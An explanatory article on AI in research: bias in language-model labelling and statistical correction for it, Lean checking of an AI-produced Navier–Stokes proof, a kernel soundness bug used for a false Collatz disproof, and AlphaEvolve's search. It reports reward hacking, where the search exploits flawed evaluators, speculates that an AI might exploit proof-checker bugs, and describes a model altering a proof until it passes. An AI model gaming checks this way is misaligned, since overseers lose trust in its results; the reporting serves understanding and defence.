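Yang and Wang then re-analysed two published studies, replacing the human labellers with eight language models. One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. The human raters' essay scores had given an effect size of 0.44, while the models' scores gave between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

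The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. The original result may not be entirely right, because its labels came from crowd workers paid small sums online. But the models contradicted one another, so they cannot all be correct.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) reports that models' errors in labelling interviews were associated with characteristics of the people interviewed, and that the labels misrepresented how answers varied with refugee status and with the sex of a person's eldest child. Models can also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a bias towards leniency, which can make an online community look safer than it is, and a bias towards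 neutrality, which can make public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who changed models halfway through a project could therefore reverse a conclusion without changing the analysis.

### How often the conclusions change

To measure how often this happens, Baumann and colleagues assembled 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, such as judging a text's political ideology or detecting humour. They ran 18 language models on the texts with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, first with the human labels and then with the model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

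GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. Its labels produced a difference in 26% of the cases where none existed, missed 32% of the real differences and reversed another 4%. Averaged equally over hypotheses with and without a real difference, its risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

Labels assigned at random had a risk of 53%, little worse than the smallest models. Unlike those models, they missed nearly every real difference and produced false ones only 8% of the time, because random labels contain no pattern for a statistical test to detect. A model's errors often do contain a pattern, which can be mistaken for a real difference.

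More accurate models were generally safer, but the team found some cases where labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, and still carried a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Prompt style made very little difference. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was within 10% of its true size only 2.7% of the time.

It is easy to read too much into these rates. The team treated the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which the human labellers disagreed. It also counted a conclusion as wrong if the p-value, the probability of seeing at least so large a difference by chance, moved from 0.04 to 0.06, crossing the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though the evidence is almost the same in both cases. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained frequent far from it. GPT-4o is also old by late 2026, and current models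 may do better.

The freedom to choose a model and a prompt also makes cheating easy. A dishonest researcher using only the study's models and prompts could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reversed 68% of the real differences. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan, then run the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. This prevents them from tuning the prompt to get a false result from that model.

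Thomas and colleagues tested this safeguard on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. About 73% of the prompts and settings that had produced a false result on one model failed to produce one on the next. In a preregistered test, six of seven failed. The safeguard prevents researchers from trying different prompts and settings until they get the result they want, but the new model may still have its own biases.

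*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that changing the model reversed the sign of an effect in one study. In another, different models made similar errors, so their estimates agreed, but the text-generating models overestimated the effect. Repeating an analysis with several models is a sensible check, but it cannot detect an error they share.

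Human labels gave the best protection in Baumann and colleagues' tests. Simply merging some human labels with the model's left the rate of false differences above 30%, while using 100 human labels alone cut it to about 10%. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%. Using a hand-labelled sample to pick the best model lowered that risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. But relying only on human labels discards whatever information thousands of model labels contain.

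### Correcting a model without understanding it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to keep that information without trusting the model. The model labels a large number of texts, N, and the researcher computes the average. People then label a smaller random sample of n texts, which the model labels too. The average difference between the model's labels and the human ones estimates the model's bias, and the researcher subtracts it:

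corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

Here f is the model's label, y is the human label, x̃ᵢ are the texts that only the model has labelled, and xⱼ are the texts in the hand-labelled sample. The variance of the estimate is

var(f)/N + var(f − Y)/n

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the articles in a newspaper archive blame the government for something. A model labels 10,000 articles and marks 30% of them positive. In a random sample of 500 others, the model marks 160 positive and human labellers mark 130. The model has 45 false positives and 15 false negatives, so it is right 88% of the time. It overcounts positives by 30 out of 500, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

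The difference f − Y is 1 for the 45 false positives, −1 for the 15 false negatives and 0 for everything else. Its variance is 60/500 − 0.06², or 0.1164. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.21/10,000 + 0.1164/500, which is about 0.00025, and the interval is plus or minus 3.1 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
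| Model labels alone | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 26% | ± 3.8 points |
| Corrected estimate | 24% | ± 3.1 points |

The interval based on the model labels alone is the narrowest and the most misleading, because it accounts for random variation in which articles the researcher sampled but not for labelling mistakes. Collecting more model labels would narrow the interval further, but it would still be centred on the wrong number.

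The corrected estimate is lower than the human one because the model marked 32% of the hand-labelled sample positive but only 30% of the larger set. This suggests that the sample contained slightly too many positive articles, and the correction subtracts the extra two points. The researcher would need about 760 human labels to match the corrected estimate's precision without the model, so the 10,000 model labels saved about 260 hand labels. That is useful but far from enough to replace the human labellers. Even an unlimited number of model labels would narrow the interval only to about 3.0 points.

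The method works for any model because the model's own rate of positive labels cancels out. Over repeated samples, the first term averages to that rate and the second to that rate minus the true rate, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the true rate. If a model marked every article positive, the estimate would be 100% minus a surplus of 74%, or 26%, which is exactly the human estimate. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size, although the interval is only approximate when samples are small. Survey statisticians have long used the same subtraction, which they call the "difference estimator".

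A poor model can still widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every model label by a number λ, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. A λ of 0 ignores the model, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. In the newspaper example, the best λ is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 24.7%, plus or minus 2.7 points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can gain more precision by keeping the model's probabilities instead of converting them to yes or no.

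The same subtraction corrects comparisons between groups. In the antibiotic example, the model's labels show a difference of −9.6 points between treated and untreated patients. With enough hand-labelled records from both groups, the researcher would find that the model's average error also differs by about −9.6 points. Subtracting that error from the original difference would leave roughly zero, which is the correct answer.

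Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied their method to AlphaFold. Biologists had used its predictions to ask whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions with no fixed shape. Treating the predictions as correct greatly overstated the association. Their method needed 316 hand-labelled data points to establish that the association was real, compared with 799 without AlphaFold.

Baumann and colleagues were less enthusiastic about two related corrections they tested. Both sharply reduced false differences, but they missed more of the real ones, by up to 60 percentage points compared with merging human and model labels. Part of this loss comes from using confidence intervals that account for errors in the model's labels. A researcher who treats 10,000 doubtful labels as facts will detect many small real differences, but also many that don't exist. The team also found that 1,000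 human labels alone did better on average than any method using a model, so the savings expected in theory can be small or absent in practice.

The calculation does not depend on how the model works, so researchers can use it even when the model is opaque. Inspecting the model might explain why it misses rashes in treated patients, such as by revealing that it relies on a shortcut, but the hand labels measure how much the misses distort the result. The correction applies only to averages and comparisons. It does not identify which articles the model mislabelled, so it does not help someone who has to act on a single label.

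### What the guarantee requires

Researchers must choose the hand-labelled sample at random. They often want to label the texts the model is least sure about, but its errors on those texts are likely to be unusual. If the model's surplus of positives among those articles were 15 points instead of 6, the corrected estimate would be 15%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Researchers may sample difficult texts more heavily if they know each text's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, but every text must have some chance. They must also settle on the model and prompt before using the sample. If they tune the prompt on the 500 hand-labelled articles, the model will probably make fewer errors on them than on the other 10,000.

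Human labels can be wrong too, and the correction moves the estimate towards whatever the labellers measured. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how unreliable human labels can be. The three authors, all doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Nearly all of the 13 language models agreed with the human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with one another, while crowd workers did worse.

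Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person should not automatically count as the model's error. Their labellers had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, so a professional team would probably have agreed more often. A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is not necessarily safe to use without correction, because its errors could still fall mainly on one group. Baumann and colleagues, who had removed the disputed texts, found no clear link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

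A clearer codebook can improve agreement among labellers. Agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on one task when Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules. For texts that remain ambiguous, they recommend reporting a range. If 20% of the articles are clearly positive and another 8% could reasonably be labelled either way, the share of positive articles is between 20% and 28%.

A codebook that leaves out part of what the researcher means creates a specification gap. For example, if the rules for identifying protests omit strikes, careful labellers will leave them out, and so will a model that follows the rules perfectly. In simulations, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found that an incomplete codebook caused a bias that correction could not remove, even as the model's error rate approached zero.

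The hand-labelled texts must also come from the same population as the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in underwater images from 2014 and used hand labels from 2013 to correct the count, but the proportion of plankton had changed between the years. In the newspaper example, suppose the model marks 40% of the following year's articles positive. Subtracting the old 6 points gives 34%, but the right answer is about 36% if the model's error rates for positive and negative articles have stayed the same. When more articles are positive, the model has more chances to miss one and fewer to wrongly mark one positive, so it overcounts by less. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a method for this case, but it depends on the error rates staying the same, which only new hand labels can confirm.

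Vilhuber (2026) warns in *Randomness in large language models* that identical requests can produce different labels and that companies sometimes update their models without telling users. Random variation does not bias the correction as long as the same process labels both sets of texts. But if the company updates the model after the researcher has checked the 500 articles and before the model labels the other 10,000, the human labellers will have measured the old model's bias. Researchers can reduce this risk by having the model label both sets at the same time, or by running a model with publicly available weights on their own computers.

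## The Navier–Stokes proof and what a proof checker certifies

A researcher with a hand-labelled sample can measure how often a model errs and subtract the effect of those errors. Mathematicians can't treat a proof that way, because a single false step may leave the theorem unproved. When an AI system produces a long proof, they want every step checked, and a computer can check them all if the proof is written in Lean. OpenAI relied on this kind of check in September 2026, when it announced a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

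The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water, air and other fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇·u = 0

Here, u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation rules out compression. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called blow-up.

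In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Its official description contains four statements. According to A and B, solutions always stay smooth when there is no outside force, and according to C and D, they can break down under some smooth force. A and C concern a fluid filling infinite space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space.

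OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set some groups of agents, copies of a language model that work on their own with tools, to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had a proof of C and D. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and get it checked. For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

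The hard part is keeping the force f smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and then choose f to balance the equation, but a force chosen this way normally becomes infinite too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that narrows and stretches as it spins faster. Its acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become huge but cancel so precisely that the force needed to make up the difference stays smooth.

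Much of the strategy came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced blow-up in related equations by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions, but they used a force that wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work he had done using its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models. Checking the Lean code cannot settle this dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from.

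### How a proof checker works

About a hundred years ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements. In the version in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), each statement B must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Someone could check such a list without knowing what it was about. Few mathematicians write proofs this way, because the list for even a modest theorem would be enormous.

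Lean uses a different logical system, called type theory, but the checking is just as mechanical. A tiny example from de Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by the computer scientist who created Lean, has two lines:

```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The first line defines "large" as the natural number 38. The formal statement in the second line is `37 < large`. Nobody can tell what that statement means without reading the definition, and the definitions in a serious theorem may depend on many others. Most of them come from Mathlib, a shared library of more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

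Given the command `by decide`, Lean tries to find a proof by calculation and builds a proof term, a complete formal expression of the argument. In type theory every expression has a type. The type of the number 38 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If h is a proof of A and g is a proof of "A implies B", then applying g to h gives a proof of B, and the checker only has to confirm that h has the type that g accepts. The Navier–Stokes proof involves a vast number of such checks, none of which requires insight into fluids.

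A small program called the kernel performs these checks. The much larger programs that help people and AI systems write proofs can contain many mistakes without endangering the result, because the kernel must still approve their output. Proofs also rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Someone could cheat by adding "the Navier–Stokes equations blow up" as an axiom and proving the theorem in one line. A checking program called Comparator guards against this by comparing a submitted proof with a trusted file that contains only the statement. An example configuration in the Lean documentation permits three axioms, all standard. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection.

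This is the strongest form of output testing, because the kernel would accept the same proof term whether it came from 10,000 agents, a professor or a random text generator. But the proof establishes the intended theorem only if the kernel works properly and the formal statement expresses that theorem correctly.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 the kernel did not work properly. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

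*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a programming mistake. Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members, and the definition may have a parameter that none of those ways uses. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped the unused parameter before checking it. Someone could therefore put a nonsensical expression there and use it to prove "False", the statement that is never true. Any statement follows from "False", so the same trick could also have "proved" the conjecture.

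Lean's ordinary programs for writing proofs would have caught the nonsensical expression, but Kumar's code bypassed them and sent the definition straight to the kernel. The kernel is supposed to reject such expressions on its own. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

A second checker should have caught the error. Chris Bailey had written one, nanoda, separately and in another programming language, and it checked the parameter that the kernel skipped. But the version that people ran on the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which made it wrongly accept the expression hidden from the kernel. That bug had already been reported and fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

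The episode shows that a second check is much weaker when somebody is trying to defeat it. If two programs have unrelated bugs, an honest mistake is very unlikely to get past both, but a proof built to exploit both bugs will pass every time. Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubted that second checkers were worthwhile. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through.

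De Moura supplied some two days later. OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, which found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that separately written programs tend to fail in different places, but not that a second checker often catches errors the first one missed in ordinary proofs, because people had gone looking for these faults. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

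Lean's developers then set out to prove that a checker was correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close supervision by Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory. If set theory contains no contradiction, con-leche's checking procedure can therefore never accept a proof of False. The official kernel checked this proof. Despite the apparent circularity, a failure would now require both a mistake in con-leche and a mistake in the kernel that concealed it.

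The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same procedure. Since October, Lean users have been able to run both versions and several other checkers with one command. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians used con-leche, among other tools, when they hurried to test Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

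Users must also check that the result they see is the kernel's. The security company Trail of Bits got Lean to put check marks beside an absurdly short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a bug in a function that cuts up text, and says the kernel's soundness was not at issue.

These bugs qualify the claim that a proof's origin is irrelevant. Someone who writes a wrong proof by accident is unlikely to trigger a flaw in the kernel, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find one and exploit it. Breitner says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. Even so, a reader who knows that a proof came from such a system has good reason to run more than one up-to-date checker.

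### When Lean proves a different statement

Even a perfect kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgets this rule can write a formal statement that doesn't mean what they intended.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this rule to construct a fake proof of the Goldbach conjecture. In the version he chose, the conjecture is that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. One might express p + q = n by saying that the difference is zero:

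(p + q) − n = 0

With ordinary integers, the two equations are equivalent. With Lean's natural numbers, the second means only that p + q is no larger than n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n in the conjecture, so the proof takes only a few lines.

| n | (3 + 3) − n, ordinary arithmetic | (3 + 3) − n, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 |

Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof because the statement they checked is true, but that statement is not the Goldbach conjecture. Karazoupis then used ordinary arithmetic to test whether 3 + 3 equalled n for 999,998 even numbers, and it did for only one. Looking at the primes for the single case n = 20 would have exposed the trick immediately, which a seventh kernel check would not have done.

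Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, gives an example of the opposite mistake in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

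Buzzard's mistake is much less dangerous than Karazoupis's trick. It makes the statement false, so no proof of it will ever pass a sound kernel, and the failure will prompt someone to look for the cause. A mistake that weakens the statement makes the proof easier, so the mistake may go unnoticed. Finding a proof is therefore some evidence that the definitions are right, but it only helps rule out mistakes that make the statement false.

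Sometimes the existence of a proof is the best available evidence that its formal statement is correct. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A wrong definition of one of those groups would probably have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false.

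Lean can establish exactly which theorem OpenAI's agents proved, but a newspaper reader who sees "Navier–Stokes solved" may have a different one in mind. According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. This matches statement C. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force.

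### The written proof and the checked proof

OpenAI published its result as a paper for human readers together with the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that checking the code does not also check the paper.

They began with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote an incorrect proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed Lean's check, but that did not make the written proof correct.

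Such repairs are to be expected, because a model that has to produce working Lean code will revise it until the kernel accepts it, whether or not the code still follows the original argument. If a step in the paper is wrong, the model has to find a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, along with its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the published lemma.

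The second mismatch is in the proof that the fluid's velocity is unique. OpenAI needed uniqueness because finding one solution that blows up does not rule out another that stays smooth from the same initial conditions. The paper and the code both bound a term involving pressure, but the bounds and the methods used to derive them differ.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean accepted a complete argument that uses the weaker lemma and the different bound. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not allege any error in the paper, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. A mathematician who used the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in another problem would be relying on a claim that Lean has not checked.

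Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No computer program can solve the halting problem, so none can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. An expert can still compare one particular paper with one particular Lean file, as they did.

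One way to answer them is to treat the Lean code as the proof and the paper as a commentary on it. Buzzard already works somewhat like this. In a post excerpted on the link blog skybrian, he recalls receiving a 12-page counterexample written by an AI system. He immediately replied that he did not read informal mathematics by AI and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. This avoids the translation problem for readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true. It helps much less if they want to learn the argument, because they then need prose they can trust.

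### Buzzard's four questions

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

The retractions are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. If three retractions fell at random among the 722 papers, all three would land on papers without code about one time in six, and these three may not be separate mistakes. A better argument is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a wrong sign. But the kernel checks only statements that appear in the code, and a paper's Lean code may not include its main theorem.

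Buzzard therefore proposes four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them briefly. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the proof use only the stated axioms? And does a second kernel also accept the proof?

Asking the first question reveals the most problems in OpenAI's collection. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. He has no reason to expect that the remaining theorems will fail his tests,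 but notes that nobody has tested many of them.

Compiling the code can take so much memory and processing power that few people are able to check the proof independently. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiling the 13 million lines quickly exhausted his computer's memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

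The website Artificial Wasteland checked 26 Lean files of its own against the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and an update had changed the list of axioms for eight theorems without changing the theorems' meaning. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small site examining itself, but as the Goldbach example would suggest, the errors were in how people described the results, not in the proofs.

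### Proofs as answers and proofs as explanations

A theorem could pass all four tests and still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which lets people grasp why something is true and use the ideas elsewhere. Until recently the two usually came together, because nobody could produce a very long logical proof without some understanding of the problem. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede call the result an "answer" and reserve "solution" for a proof that is both correct and intelligible.

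William Thurston took this view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), arguing that mathematicians' real work is to advance human understanding. He recalled the unease over the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 with the help of a computer that checked a great many cases. He thought the unease came mostly from a wish to understand why the theorem was true, since few people doubted that it was.

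Yehuda Rav went further in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined an infallible machine that could instantly determine whether any conjecture was true, and thought it would be a disaster for mathematics. Proofs contain the methods and connections that mathematicians carry from one problem to the next, and a machine that only labelled conjectures true or false would not provide them.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied the argument to AI companies. Their declaration, published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it nearly always required new ideas, which others then studied and simplified until students could learn them.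 If AI systems can solve such problems without that process, counting solved problems no longer measures the understanding mathematicians cared about. This is also a specification gap, but in the choice of goal rather than in the Lean code.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority and does not know them to be true until he has convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not know to be true, because they have never read the proofs. A reliabilist would say that a well-tested kernel is at least as good a reason for belief as a journal's referees.

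Others place far more value on the verified answer. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. His original proof was so hard to check that he led a project to formalise it. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues similarly warn in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that proofs have grown so sophisticated that they stretch the limits of human comprehension.

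Formal checking can also come before understanding and help produce it. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, still had doubts about one of his theorems and asked for a formal proof. According to a presentation by the Lean project, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it. Scholze said that Lean had helped the team find their way through the "thick jungle" of his proof.

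The value of a bare answer depends on how people will use it. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) compares AI proofs to software for calculating integrals, which gives no insight but is exactly what many applied mathematicians need. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies in effect that people who lack understanding rarely know which question to ask, so the answer they get may not be the one they needed. His point is strong for Navier–Stokes because most of the value lies in learning how the equations blow up. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so knowing only that the equations can blow up has no immediate practical use.

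Duede and De Toffoli want an intelligible argument about fluids, and none of these critics is asking for an explanation of OpenAI's model. Duede saw no harm in the neural network's opacity in the knot study. Readers can look for an argument about fluids in OpenAI's paper, the Lean code and the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on the problem, which at least express the ideas in words and mathematical symbols.

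Some institutions have begun to test whether authors understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video gives reviewers evidence of an author's understanding, which no proof checker can provide, although a determined author could presumably rehearse an explanation of a proof without understanding it.

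## Programs searched for against an automatic score

In many problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the tightest packing or the fastest program. A computer can score each attempt, whereas Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to search for programs with high scores. Some of its results are easy for anyone to verify, but this kind of search can also find programs that score well because of mistakes in the scoring.

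### How AlphaEvolve searches

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and gives it a numerical score. A language model receives some of the best-scoring candidates and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go back to the model for another round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes work on encryption software in which a program had to be correct as well as high-scoring to stay in the pool of candidates.

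In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually asked AlphaEvolve's language model to write a search program instead of producing the mathematical object itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One request to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

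The team found these search programs hard to interpret, and a final result often came from a chain of several. But nobody needs to understand the search to check what it found. One of the problems concerns difference bases, sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6:

1 − 0 = 1, 6 − 4 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4, 6 − 1 = 5, 6 − 0 = 6

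Mathematicians want a small set that covers a large n, so they divide the square of the set's size by n and look for a low value. The value here is 16/6, or about 2.67. The best known value was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve found a set with a value of 2.6390, but only after the team had shown it code for a known construction. Anyone with the set can confirm the result by subtracting its numbers from one another.

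Another problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. If the spheres have radius 1, a checker has to confirm that the centres in each of the 175,528 pairs of outer spheres are at least 2 apart. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, so its result shows that 593 spheres are possible but can't rule out 594. The best proven upper limit is 868.

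Across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. It did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. This behavior, often called reward hacking, doesn't require any intention to deceive. The search keeps whatever scores highest, and a candidate that exploits a flaw may score higher than any real solution.

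A common flaw in evaluators is checking a condition only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, yet it falls to −1 halfway between them. A person would be unlikely to propose this function by accident, but a search whose score improves with negative values would tend to find functions like it.

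The team first tried a problem about how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator scored it by estimating areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. Such errors are easy to recognise on this problem because mathematicians had already proved that the true value is at most 0.411. On a problem with no proven limit, a slightly inflated score could have been mistaken for a discovery.

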